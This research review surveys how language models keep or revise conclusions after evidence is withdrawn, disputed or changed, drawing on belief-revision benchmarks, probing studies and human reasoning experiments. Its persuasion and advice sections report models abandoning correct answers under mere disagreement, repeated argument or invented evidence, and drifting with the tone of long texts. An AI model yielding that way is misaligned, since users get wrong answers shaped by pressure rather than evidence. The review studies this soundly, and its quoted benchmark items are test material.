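Writing a brief reason before answering raised accuracy on the candidate task's keep cases from 46.7% to 74.5%, while accuracy on update cases fell by about one point. So the models got better at telling the cases apart, rather than just more reluctant to change their answers. Qwen3-32B improved in the same way with extended thinking in DeReLab. Qwen3-14B gained the most, going from 17.1% to 97.5% on keep cases without losing any update cases. OLMo-2-7B and Mistral-7B hardly improved and still got fewer than 14% of keep cases right.

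These gains limit how far the study's findings generalise. Much of the over-revision comes from models that had to answer with one letter or word, and the largest model had 32 billion weights. The study is therefore weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, which usually reason at some length.

Telling a model to be careful did much less. Park and colleagues tried 13 instructions on five of the models, including one not to change an answer "merely because a withdrawal occurred". Instructions to judge from the remaining evidence helped most, raising accuracy on keep cases by an average of 3.2 points when models answered immediately. General advice to be accurate raised it by 1.4 points. Training the models on withdrawal cases helped far more.

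### Blocking access to earlier text

A model that answers wrongly after a withdrawal might be relying too much on its earlier answer or failing to go back to the original evidence. To investigate, Park and colleagues interfered with attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on the numbers stored for each earlier piece of text. At the last position of the input, where the model computes the first word of its reply, they blocked direct attention to the evidence, to the model's earlier answer, or to both.

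With full access, the nine models in this experiment had an accuracy of 51.3% on the candidate task's keep cases. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points when the researchers blocked the earlier answer and fell by 12.3 points when they blocked the evidence. This might suggest that the earlier answer does no harm and that the models consult the scores again.

Park and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, for good reasons. The average combines opposite effects, since blocking the earlier answer helped Qwen3-4B by 22.2 points and hurt Gemma-3-4B by 17.9. The block also leaves other routes open, because the last position can still use the numbers the model computed for the withdrawal message and the repeated question after reading everything before them. On FOLIO, blocking both the evidence and the earlier answer changed average accuracy by about a point or less. Perhaps the models gave answers they tend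 to give regardless of the text, or the information reached them by another route.

The bAbI results suggest that such substitutes exist. On keep cases, blocking the evidence lowered performance by 7.4 points and blocking the earlier answer lowered it by 9.0, but blocking both lowered it by 39.3, as we would expect if either could stand in for the other. However, the runs with full access used different software and separately generated first answers, so some of the smaller differences may not be due to the blocking.

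### Changing an answer because someone disagrees

Models change their answers when evidence is withdrawn, but also when someone merely disagrees with them. That isn't always a mistake, because a reliable adviser's opinion is itself evidence. To judge whether a change was justified, we need to know how much weight the opinion deserves.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, ran an experiment in which this can be calculated. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B for the latitude of a city and gave it two options. They then told it that another model had chosen the same option, chosen the other one, or given an answer they didn't reveal. They also stated this adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The adviser didn't exist, so the researchers could try every combination on 2,000 questions.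 In half the conditions, they hid Gemma's first answer from it by replacing the answer with "xx" in the conversation.

They measured confidence from the probabilities that the model assigned to the two options, adjusted to match how often it was actually right. If the model has confidence p in its answer, and an adviser with accuracy a picks the other option, Bayes' rule gives

new confidence = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

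If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%, and it should keep its answer. Switching makes sense only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's initial confidence, because only then does the result fall below 50%. Gemma switched much more readily than this when its first answer was hidden.

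| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switching is right below a confidence of | Gemma 3 12B usually switched below a confidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

When there are two options, an adviser who is right half the time is no better than a coin flip, but Gemma usually followed such an adviser unless its own confidence was at least 77%. Across all the accuracy levels, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while agreeing advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. In the example above, a drop 2.58 times the correct size would take the model from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch.

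In an ordinary chat, however, a model can see its earlier answers. After opposing advice, Gemma changed its answer 85.0% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time when it was visible. Seeing its first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it, to about 21 points too high when the adviser's choice was unknown. The experiment shows that models give contrary opinions too much weight, but when Gemma could see its first answer, this only partly offset its overconfidence. After the adviser disagreed, its final confidence in that answer was still about 9 points too high on average.

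Kumaran and colleagues found the same tendency to stick with a visible answer in GPT-4o and o1-preview. GPT-4o also gave too much weight to opposing advice, but they could not test o1-preview for this because OpenAI doesn't reveal that model's probabilities. The tendency to stick with a visible answer disappeared when they told Gemma that the answer came from another model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a related effect in six open-weight models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

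### Persuasion over several messages

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested longer attempts at persuasion. It used 1,236 yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, medical research and whether a text is hateful, all of which GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence. Six models answered the questions, then received up to four messages in which GPT-4o argued for the wrong answer through repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. After each message, the researchers asked the question again without adding this exchange to the conversation, because a model may politely reject an argument and still change its answer.

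The robustness score is 100 minus the percentage of answers that had gone from right to wrong by the fourth message. GPT-4o-mini scored 84.0 on general knowledge and 88.2 on hateful texts, but only 42.9 on medical questions. Llama-3.2-3B scored below 5 on all three, and 82.5% of its changes came after the first message. Larger models were not reliably more robust. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 49.3, while a model from the same family with ten times as many weights averaged 32.5. Asking the models to state their confidence made them give way sooner.

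Despite its striking numbers, the study alone can't show poor judgement, because every message argues for a wrong answer and so it contains only cases where the model should keep its conclusion. Some messages also contain invented evidence. A reader who can't check a statistic has some reason to move towards it, but a model that drops B while B still has the highest score does not. The results count most against the models that gave way at once on questions of common knowledge.

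### Drift over long contexts

A model's stated opinions can also change when nobody is trying to change them. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, had them do something that filled up their context, and asked the question again.

In one set of experiments, two models spent ten rounds discussing a moral dilemma or a request that might be unsafe. After a debate, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions, DeepSeek-V3.1 44.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 24.9%. When the other model argued only from relevant facts, GPT-5's figure rose to 72.7%. On a scale of agreement from 0 to 100, GPT-5's answers moved about 29 points from its first position in both settings. The models also chose actions that imply a position, and GPT-5's choices changed in about 40% of cases.

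The length of the conversation mattered less than the paper's title suggests. When Geng and colleagues varied the number of rounds from two to ten, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed most of their stated positions early on, and only their actions kept changing as the conversation grew. Models from different companies also often disagree on the questions used. There is no answer key for a moral dilemma, and changing one's mind about it after ten rounds of argument may be reasonable.

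In the other experiments, models came closer to changing their conclusions without evidence. They read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, then answered 51 survey questions on issues such as gun control and single-use plastics. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 18.4% and GPT-5 changed 13.5%, generally in the direction of the text. When the models did their own web research on the same topics, the figures were lower. GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its answers, which suggests that it doesn't change many of them just because it is asked twice.

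To find which sentences were responsible, Geng and colleagues then took a smaller set of texts and questions and blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to each question. Conservative texts shifted 90% of Grok 4's answers both before and after they blanked out the 200 closest sentences. The researchers infer that the general tone of the reading moves the model more than any particular argument in it. If so, the model is giving up positions for reasons that have little to do with those positions. But similarity in meaning is a rough guide to relevance, as the researchers acknowledge, and a long book can make a case for a policy without mentioning it.

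### Where the two views agree and conflict

The view that models hold on to conclusions too long and the view that they give them up too easily both predict that a model can answer correctly, read something new and then go wrong because it hasn't worked out what the text now supports. On both views, reasoning first should therefore help, as it did in DeReLab and in the withdrawal tests. There should also be a trade-off between models. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) reports one in a related task, following a user's opinions over many sessions. Of the seven models tested, including GPT-4o, those that adapted most readily to the user drifted, while those that kept to the facts missed real changes in the user's opinions.

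The two views conflict over which cases a model will get wrong. Qwen3-32B was tested in both DeReLab and the withdrawal study, answering at once each time. It showed inertia on DeReLab's default rules, usually failing to revise after a defeating fact. It over-revised on FOLIO, getting 40.8% of keep cases and 95.4% of update cases right. On the candidate task it made almost no errors of either kind. So neither view describes this model in general.

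The form of the new text may explain the difference. In the withdrawal study, the user announces that a statement no longer counts, and the model only has to decide what follows. In DeReLab, the model has to work out that a new fact undermines its conclusion. A model that reacts strongly to announcements and misses unannounced consequences would produce both results. Researchers could test this by starting from one set of facts and removing the support for the same conclusion in two ways, by openly withdrawing a statement and by adding an exception.

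The two views also imply different effects for a practical remedy, removing the model's earlier answer from the context. This should help if models cling to what they have said, but it should make things worse if they give way too easily, because the earlier answer is part of what keeps them steady. When Gemma 3 12B faced opposing advice, its final confidence was about 9 points too high with its earlier answer visible and 30 points too low with the answer hidden.

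## The view that models keep no reliable record of what the text supports

Qwen3-32B kept outdated conclusions in one test, dropped sound ones in another, and made almost no errors of either kind when it had to choose among three candidates. The third view attributes these differences to how hard the evidence is to keep track of. With only three scores to compare, a model can check them again to see whether the earlier winner still wins. A model that has lost track of the evidence has to guess whether a new message matters, and only then does its tendency to keep or change answers affect the result. On this view, inertia and over-revision are two ways of guessing, so one model can easily show both.

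*A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (2026) gives an example of each from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. The model had to judge from a series of reports whether something was normal or anomalous. In one case it switched to "anomalous", with a probability of 0.53, after a single weak report that should have left its conclusion alone. In another, an old report arrived late, and the model gave it as much weight as the current one. (The researchers had removed the times from the reports, which made the old one harder to recognise.)

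Two hand-picked examples don't prove much, but the view makes predictions we can check. A model without a reliable record should contradict itself when we ask about the same text in different ways. It should also do worse when there is more to keep track of, whether it should revise its conclusion or keep it.

### Listing every hypothesis that survives

Most tests ask for a single answer, which a model can get right for the wrong reason. In *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to list, after every message, all the hypotheses that the evidence still allowed. Their test, BeliefTrack, has two games. One adapts Wason's 2-4-6 experiment, but the model doesn't propose triples. It gets a fixed list of candidate rules, and a host tells it whether various triples fit the hidden rule. In the other game, the model gets a list of possible faults in an electric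 circuit, such as a dead battery or a broken resistor, and then a series of meter readings. A program works out the correct list after every message.

The rule game that Xu and colleagues present has ten candidate rules, including that the numbers ascend, that they add up to more than 10, that their sum is divisible by 3, and that the largest and smallest differ by at most 5.

The table follows one hypothetical game with these four rules.

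| Turn | What the host says | Rules still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-4-9 fits | Ascending; sum over 10; sum divisible by 3 |
| 2 | 1-3-5 doesn't fit | Sum over 10 |
| 3 | 9-8-1 fits | Sum over 10 |
| 4 | Correction: 1-3-5 does fit | Sum divisible by 3 |

The first triple rules out the fourth rule, because 9 and 2 differ by 7. The second rules out "ascending" and "divisible by 3", which both predicted that 1-3-5 would fit. The third, 9-8-1, changes nothing at first. The correction then refutes "sum over 10", because 1, 3 and 5 add to 9, and it restores "divisible by 3". It doesn't restore "ascending", because 9-8-1 also contradicts that rule.

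Before the last turn, the model's list contained a single rule, which the correction refutes, so editing that list can't give the right answer. The model needs a record of why it ruled out each of the other rules, or it has to start again from all the evidence.

Xu and colleagues define three failures. In a failure to stay, new evidence leaves the right list unchanged, as at turn 3, but the model gives a different one. In a failure to update, a correction changes the right list, as at turn 4, but the model doesn't give the new one. In a failure to ignore noise, the model gives the right list from the evidence alone but a wrong one when an irrelevant remark is added. These remarks promote a wrong hypothesis through praise, urgency or a show of authority, such as "I am certain that the correct hypothesis is" followed by its name. The instructions tell the model to go only by the recorded results,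 so it has a clear reason to disregard the remarks, unlike the models in the persuasion experiments.

Despite their names, the first two failures don't correspond to over-revision and inertia. A model that gets the list wrong at turn 2 and repeats the wrong list at turn 3 counts as failing to stay, even though it changed nothing. A model that answers "ascending" at turn 4 counts as failing to update, even though it revised its answer. BeliefTrack therefore measures how well a model tracks the evidence, but not whether it leans towards keeping or changing its conclusions.

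### How often models lose track

In a pilot study with 135 rule games that included irrelevant remarks, Qwen3.5-Plus failed in 46.7% of cases, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 31.9% and GPT-5.2 in 20.0%. The main test used smaller open-weight models, including Qwen2.5-7B, which failed at least 97% of the time on all three measures in both games. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model that reasons before it answers.

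| Failure | Rule game, reported rate | Rule game, lowest possible rate per run | Circuit game, reported rate | Circuit game, lowest possible rate per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stay | 47.0% | 19% | 43.2% | 17% |
| To update | 60.0% | 26% | 62.7% | 28% |
| To ignore noise | 83.7% | 45% | 95.4% | 64% |

The two rates differ because Xu and colleagues ran every test item three times and counted it as a failure if any run went wrong. If a model errs in a share *p* of runs, and each run is equally likely to go wrong, then

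reported failure rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)³

If a model errs independently in 20% of runs, it gets all three right with probability 0.8³, or 0.512, so its reported error rate is about 49%. The columns of lowest possible rates reverse this calculation. If the model fails on the same items every time, its error rate per run equals the reported rate, so the true rate per run lies between the lowest possible rate and the reported one. The strict rule makes sense for anyone who needs a dependable model, but a reported 60% doesn't mean the model mishandles 60% of corrections. If the pilot used the same rule, GPT-5.2 may have erred in as few as 7% of runs.

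Even the lowest figures are high for a task that needs only simple arithmetic or a table lookup. The result for noise is the least certain because it is based on 43 test conversations per game.

Failures also became more common as the evidence moved further back in the conversation. Models drifted away from the right list as more redundant evidence followed it, and they handled a correction worse when more turns separated it from the mistaken result. Both effects would be expected if models keep no reliable record of what the text supports. A tendency to stick to earlier conclusions would explain only the second, since a model that sticks to the right list would keep it when redundant evidence arrives.

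One transcript shows how a model can lose a sound conclusion that nobody has challenged. The only rule left was that the middle number is either the highest or the lowest of the three, and the model had correctly kept it for several turns. It then went back to the triple 9, −3, −6, which the host had said didn't fit. The middle number, −3, is neither the highest nor the lowest, so the rule was consistent with the host's answer. The model worked out that the triple broke the rule, but then crossed the rule out as if the host had said the triple did fit, which left no rules. It noted that something was wrong, checked again, repeated the mistake and gave an empty list.

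The result was over-revision, since the model gave up a conclusion that the text still supported. It did so because it had confused an old triple with the host's verdict on it, not because it gave new evidence too much weight.

### A right hypothesis that ranks first and goes missing

To find out why the lists were wrong, Xu and colleagues stopped conversations at each turn, asked the model to rank all the hypotheses, and tracked the rank of one that the evidence supported. In failures to stay, that hypothesis fell in the ranking although nothing had counted against it. In failures to update, hypotheses that the correction had restored often stayed near the bottom. Irrelevant remarks also lowered the rank of correct hypotheses.

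In other cases, the model ranked a right hypothesis first but still left it off its list. Similarly, models in DeReLab correctly identified a fact as weakening their conclusion and then kept the conclusion. One interpretation is that the model has a reliable record but fails to use it when it writes its answer.

The evidence does not fully support that interpretation. Ranking hypotheses is a different and easier task, because a model can put the likeliest one first without deciding whether it is consistent with every piece of evidence. Chance may also play a part, since the rankings were generated without randomness, while answers in the main test could vary from run to run.

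The example that Xu and colleagues print is not a clean case either. The readings pointed to a break in the fourth resistor, and according to the instructions, such a break leaves a voltage across that resistor. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the instructions give a voltage of zero, and it chose another fault. It had misread the instructions, so it failed to track what the text supported, rather than failing to report what it had tracked.

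*When Context Changes* (2026) looked for a record inside models using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a particular piece of information from a model's internal numbers. In several open-weight models, probes could often recover the current value of a fact when the model's answer gave the old one. Interventions in two model families, Qwen and Pythia, linked these errors to attention that had shifted towards the old values.

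So the models had not lost the new information, as expected when the whole conversation stays in the context. But a transcript does not mark which of two statements is current. The probe results suggest that models hold enough information to determine this, although a trained classifier may be doing some of the selecting that the model failed to do.

### Implied changes in long histories

Unlike BeliefTrack, where the host announces every correction, STALE tests changes that are implied and never announced. Chao and colleagues placed each pair of old and new messages in a history of 50 conversations, about 150,000 tokens (pieces of words) long, or roughly the length of a novel. The other conversations are unrelated to the fact that changed.

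Half of the 400 cases are like the move from Seattle to Portland, where both messages concern the same fact (a co-referential conflict). The other half are like the cyclist's broken leg, where a change in one fact undermines another (a propagated conflict). The researchers asked three kinds of question about each case. For the cyclist they are:

- A direct question: does the user still commute to the office by bike?
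- A question that presupposes the old fact: since the user enjoys the daily bike commute, can you recommend a new scenic route for tomorrow?
- A practical request that mentions neither message: I have to be at the office for a meeting tomorrow morning, so what is the best way to get there?

A good answer to the second question points out that the user can't currently cycle. A good answer to the third suggests something like a taxi without a reminder about the leg. The researchers asked each question separately and gave the model the full history each time.

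| Model and type of conflict | Direct question | Presupposes the old fact | Practical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | 92.0% | 30.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, linked facts | 69.0% | 14.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, same fact | 76.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, linked facts | 42.0% | 3.5% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.4, same fact | 35.0% | 2.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4, linked facts | 9.0% | 2.0% | 17.0% |

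Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 55.2% across all six settings, and GPT-5.4 averaged 15.7%. Both models date from early 2026, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

The best evidence in STALE for the view that models lack a reliable record comes from Gemini. In the same-fact cases, it recognised that the old fact was out of date 92% of the time when asked directly, but resisted the old fact only 30% of the time when a question took it for granted. So in at least 62% of these cases it recognised the change and still went along with the old fact. A single record of where the user lives couldn't produce both answers. GPT-5.4 was also inconsistent in the other direction. On linked facts, it gave suitable practical advice more often than it recognised, when asked, that the old fact had lapsed.

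The errors on presupposing questions could come from inertia, with the model still relying on the old fact. They could also come from the model accepting whatever it read last, because the question is the latest piece of text and it presupposes that the user still cycles. The answers alone can't separate the two explanations, but inertia can't fully explain the errors, since Gemini readily dropped the old fact under direct questioning.

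Some of the models' scores may be too low. In one of the paper's examples, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The designers conclude that the user has left Portland, but the user could be on holiday. The grading reduces this problem a little by counting a direct answer as right if it recognises that the old fact may no longer hold. The grader, a language model, agreed with people on 95.8% of 240 answers, and most of its mistakes were rejecting answers that people accepted.

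### Retrieving the new fact and answering from the old one

Many assistants use a memory system that saves notes from past conversations and retrieves those that best match the current question, instead of rereading a long history each time. Chao and colleagues tested five existing systems, all with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers. That model scored 8.7% without a memory system, and of the five, only LightMem did better, at 17.8%.

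An obvious suspicion is that the systems failed to find the new message, so the researchers checked what LightMem had retrieved.

| Question | New fact among the 20 notes retrieved | Old fact ranked first | Wrong answer although the new fact was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 77.5% | 88.2% | 56.1% |
| Presupposes the old fact | 77.5% | 84.5% | 99.0% |
| Practical request | 67.8% | 25.5% | 78.6% |

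In most cases, the answering model had the new fact and still got the answer wrong. For example, one user had lived in Seattle for years and later mentioned settling into a place in Austin. When asked directly, the model answered that the user had moved to Austin, but when asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it gave advice about Seattle. For that second question, the old note ranked first among those retrieved, and the best note about Austin ranked tenth.

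The problem starts when LightMem saves the new message. In 60.5% of cases it ranked the old note among the three most closely related to the new one, but it marked only 3.3% of these old notes for updating. When it didn't, both notes stayed in memory with nothing to show which was current. Chao and colleagues' own system resolves such conflicts as soon as a message arrives, and it did far better with the same answering model.

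GPT-4o-mini is an old and small model, so these results may reflect the model more than memory systems. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of an obsolete fact with two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. It used numbered statements in which a later statement replaces an earlier one on the same subject. For example, an early statement attributes *The Marriage of Figaro* to Pierre Beaumarchais, and a later one attributes it to Thomas Kyd. The instructions tell the models that higher numbers are newer and that they should rely only on the statements, so they don't have to infer that anything has changed.

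Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B answered 74 questions, each accompanied by four statements. When these were the newest statement and three unrelated ones, both models got every question right. When the obsolete statement replaced one of the unrelated ones, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. All 50 errors gave the obsolete answer.

Qwen2.5-7B's 33 right answers out of 74 are close to what random guessing between the two names would give, as we would expect of a model that can't tell which statement is current. Other results from the same study suggest that it also favours the old value. When a search program chose the statements from a longer collection, the model got 25.7% of the questions with an obsolete statement right, and only 12.2% when the program supplied about eight times as many statements. The newest statement was always included, so guessing between the old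 and new values would have done better. The model may favour the old value because of its training rather than the order of the text, since Beaumarchais really did write the play and many of the other obsolete statements are also true in the real world. Both models had to answer without explaining, and newer models that reason first may well do better.

### Whether models keep track as they read

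A reader of a novel usually updates her picture of the story as she goes, so that by the time someone asks where a character is, she already knows. Chao and colleagues looked for signs of this in two Qwen3.5 models by measuring attention. When the models processed the final question, they drew on both the old and the new conversation. When they processed the new conversation, they drew very little on the old one. The models seem not to have reconciled the two messages on reading the second, and to have left the matter until somebody asked. (Attention is only a rough guide to what influences an answer, and the comparison used at most 20 cases per group.)

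The strongest reply to this view comes from Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) in *Stories in Space*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B short stories and asked it after each sentence to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was from 0 to 10. The ratings followed the plot. In one story, the happiness rating dropped when the hero fell into a hole, the sadness rating rose when he found frightened creatures trapped further down, and both reversed when he rescued them.

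The researchers then gave the model the same text without any question and recorded its internal numbers after each sentence. Probes trained on 2,500 stories could predict the ratings on 500 new ones from these numbers, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. So the model was keeping a running estimate of the story's mood before anyone asked for it. When the researchers shifted the internal numbers toward a particular emotion, the ratings moved too, which suggests that the model uses this estimate when it answers.

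The mood of a story is easy to keep up to date, because it belongs to the story as a whole and a model can estimate it fairly well from the general drift of the sentences. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test anything that applies to one particular character. Geng and colleagues found that the tone of a long text shifted Grok 4's opinions more than the text's arguments did, which fits this explanation well. A model may follow tone closely and still lose track of facts about particular characters, such as where each one lives.

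*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tested whether models can track the locations, states and relations of things in natural stories, which readers must often infer from events. Models with fewer than a billion weights could do this, and some models were more accurate than people. Both models and people became less accurate as the situations became more complex. These results are a serious objection to any claim that models don't track such facts at all, but correct answers don't show whether a model kept a record while reading or worked out the answer when asked.

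Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, mainly with CodeLlama-13B, an older open-weight model. The model reads what seven boxes contain, then a series of operations such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2", and then completes a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". If it updates its record of the boxes with each operation, its internal numbers at the end should show where every item is. If it works out the answer only when asked, they should show the contents of Box 1 and little else.

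Tang and colleagues trained probes to predict either the contents of the queried box or the location of every object. For objects mentioned in the text, the contents probes were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The location probes were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. The model therefore appears to gather what it needs about the queried box only at the end. It also seems to combine the relevant operations all at once rather than in order.

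A probe's failure to find a record doesn't prove there is none, because the model may store it in a form that a simple classifier can't read, or spread it over many words. But Tang and colleagues also derived new predictions from their account and tested them. They had found that the model handles removal by marking the object as removed, without tying the mark to a particular box. If so, an instruction to remove a hat from Box 0 should make the model treat a hat in Box 3 as removed too.

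CodeLlama-13B wrongly dropped the object in 84% of such cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. When two boxes held the same kind of object and the text described removing one, the models dropped the other in 56% and 27% of cases, respectively. When the text described removing a peach and then putting it into another box, CodeLlama-13B left it out in 62% of cases, but Llama-3.1-70B did so in only 1%.

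The mistake with the hat closely resembles one from the study of withdrawn reasons, where Gemma-3-27B treated the withdrawal of a candidate's priority as the withdrawal of the candidate. In both cases the model suppressed an item when the text had cancelled only something about it. Nobody has shown that the two errors have the same cause, but a cancellation mark attached to the wrong item would produce both. This would look like over-revision in one test and, if the mark faded over a long text, like inertia in another. Tang and colleagues found that one of the removal signals weakened as the number of operations grew, although the model relied mainly on another that stayed fairly stable.

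Not all models work this way on all tasks. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes a method for tracking a series of shuffles in which each layer doubles the length covered, combining neighbouring shuffles into pairs, then pairs into fours. Eight shuffles would need three such steps. According to Tang and colleagues, models trained specially on such shuffles did learn to combine changes through their layers. They suspect their own models had less need to, because each operation names the object it affects, so the model can look for the name. Even the layered method records the overall effect of the changes rather than the state after each one.

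### Writing the record down

A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out before it produces the next word. Written reasoning removes this limit because the model can write down the state after each change and read it back, which gives it a record it would otherwise lack.

In one experiment in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B for the final order of five items that had changed places. After just two changes, the model got 3 of 100 cases right when it had to answer at once. Its wrong answers typically gave the latest change as if it were the whole state. When it wrote out intermediate steps, it got 96 right.

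In another experiment, Lee tested models on five documents in which five people swapped rooms 1,000 times. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reasoned their way to the right final rooms in all five. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 got four right, while GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna got none. Terra and Luna read each swap correctly but couldn't combine them all. When they only had to list who swapped with whom in each line, they made no mistakes, and a simple program that applied those swaps in order found the right rooms every time.

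This would explain why reasoning before answering reduced two opposite errors, inertia in DeReLab and over-revision in the candidate task. It also means the leading models of late 2026 can keep an exact record of a long series of changes when they have room to write it down, so the claim that models keep no reliable record is too strong for them in this setting.

But a room swap needs no interpretation, so a short text-matching program can read these documents as well as any model. Such a program couldn't work out that a broken leg affects a commute. A model that writes careful notes will still go wrong if it doesn't notice that a message changes something. In *When Context Changes*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong answers about the current state of complex histories even after they had finished reasoning.

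## What counts as a correct revision

All these tests compare a model's answers with an answer key, but researchers have made the keys in different ways. Wilie and colleagues made Belief-R's key by asking people, while Sadhu and colleagues made DeReLab's by writing a program that works out which fact overrides which. The method can determine which answers count as errors. Suppose a model reads that the student will study late if the library stays open, and still concludes that she will study late. This is inertia by Belief-R's key, but the answer is correct in classical logic.

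### What people conclude

In the 1989 experiment behind the library example, Byrne divided students with no training in logic into three groups. One group read only that the student will study late if she has an essay, and that she has one. *A Computational Logic Approach to the Suppression Task* (Dietz, Hölldobler and Ragni, 2012) reports that 96% of this group concluded that she will study late. The same percentage of the group that read the extra sentence about textbooks drew that conclusion, compared with 38% of the group that read about the library staying open.

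Psychologists call this drop the suppression effect. Dieussaert and colleagues later ran an experiment with more statistical power and found a smaller drop. The table gives their results for four inferences, as Stenning and van Lambalgen report them in *Human Reasoning and Cognitive Science* (2008).

| Inference | Essay rule only | With the textbook sentence | With the open-library sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
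| She has an essay, so she will study late | 90% | 94% | 60% |
| She will not study late, so she has no essay | 69% | 69% | 44% |
| She will study late, so she has an essay | 53% | 16% | 55% |
| She has no essay, so she will not study late | 49% | 22% | 49% |

In classical logic, the top two inferences are valid and the bottom two are fallacies. The sentence about the library made people less likely to draw the valid inferences, and the sentence about textbooks made them less likely to draw the fallacious ones.

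Byrne took this as evidence against the theory that people reason by applying formal rules. If they blindly applied the rule that "if A then B" and A give B, they would conclude B no matter what sentence was added. She proposed instead that people picture the situation and use what they know about libraries and textbooks to judge whether both conditions are needed or either one is enough. Chan and Chua (1994), in *Suppression of Valid Inferences*, objected that neither theory gives a principled account of how people interpret the premises.

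Stenning and van Lambalgen argue that the participants who dropped the conclusion reasoned well from premises they had understood in a non-classical way. We have to call this a failure of logic only if we assume that everyone read "if" as a logician does. They propose that people understand a rule such as the one about the essay as "if she has an essay, and nothing abnormal is the case, she will study late", and assume that nothing is abnormal until something suggests otherwise.

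In symbols, with *e* for the essay, *s* for studying late, *o* for the library being open and *ab* for something abnormal, the reader of the library version ends up with

*e* ∧ ¬*ab* → *s*, and ¬*o* → *ab*

She knows *e* but not whether *o* is true, so she can't tell whether *ab* is true, and *s* becomes unknown too. The textbook sentence adds a separate rule and doesn't affect *ab*, so *s* still follows.

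A reader who treated every unmentioned fact as false would sometimes draw the wrong conclusion. Told that the student studies late if she has an essay to write or textbooks to read, and that she has no essay, such a reader would assume there were no textbooks and conclude that she won't study late. Only 4% of Byrne's participants drew that conclusion. Dietz and colleagues therefore leave unmentioned facts unknown. They also replace Stenning and van Lambalgen's three-valued logic, in which some of the pair's technical claims turned out to be false.

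Cariani and Rips, in *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*, explain the same answers without giving up strict deduction. They think "if it was raining, Alicia got wet" covers only the situations the speakers are taking seriously, which at first are the typical ones. A remark about an umbrella adds situations where it rained and she stayed dry, so the conditional no longer holds in all of them. The inference is valid as long as the range of situations stays fixed, but the remark has changed it.

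All these accounts treat "she may or may not" as a reasonable answer. None of them shows that the people who kept the conclusion were wrong, since those people may have read the rule as having no exceptions.

### The objection to Belief-R's answer key

Belief-R's questions end with "What necessarily had to follow assuming that the above premises were true?" In classical logic, the rule that she will study late if she has an essay, together with the fact that she has one, entails that she will study late, whatever premises are added. Someone who answers by classical logic would therefore be marked wrong on every update case and right on every keep case, scoring the same 50% as a program that never changes its answer.

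Wilie and colleagues acknowledge that, taken literally, the open library is only a sufficient condition, and they rely on readers to interpret it as a necessary one. Their own checks give mixed support for this reading. Three native English speakers judged, for each "if" sentence in 100 items, whether the condition entails the result, and all three said yes every time. If the essay guarantees the studying, whether the library is open can't change the conclusion.

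One could reply that ordinary readers do infer an added requirement, so a model that talks to them should too. Strict instructions don't stop people from making this inference. Belief-R's annotators were told to choose the outcome that "logically follows", but they still chose "may or may not" for most of the items the researchers kept. Cariani and Rips also found the suppression effect among students they had told that a conclusion follows only if it must be true whenever the premises are.

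People often disagree about which revision is correct. Wilie and colleagues measured agreement among annotators with AC1, a statistic that is 0 when they agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.573 at first and rose to 0.697 after the researchers dropped the third or so of the questions on which fewer than four of the five annotators agreed. Removing the questions with the most disagreement was bound to raise AC1. A value of 0.697 implies that roughly half of the remaining questions still had one dissenter.

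Even the library example might not have received the required four votes out of five. In Byrne's experiment, 62% of the relevant group didn't draw the conclusion. If all of them had answered "may or may not", five random participants would have produced four or more such votes about 37% of the time. With the 40% from Dieussaert and colleagues, that chance falls to about 9%. Across the earlier experiments that Cariani and Rips reviewed, about half of the participants kept the conclusion.

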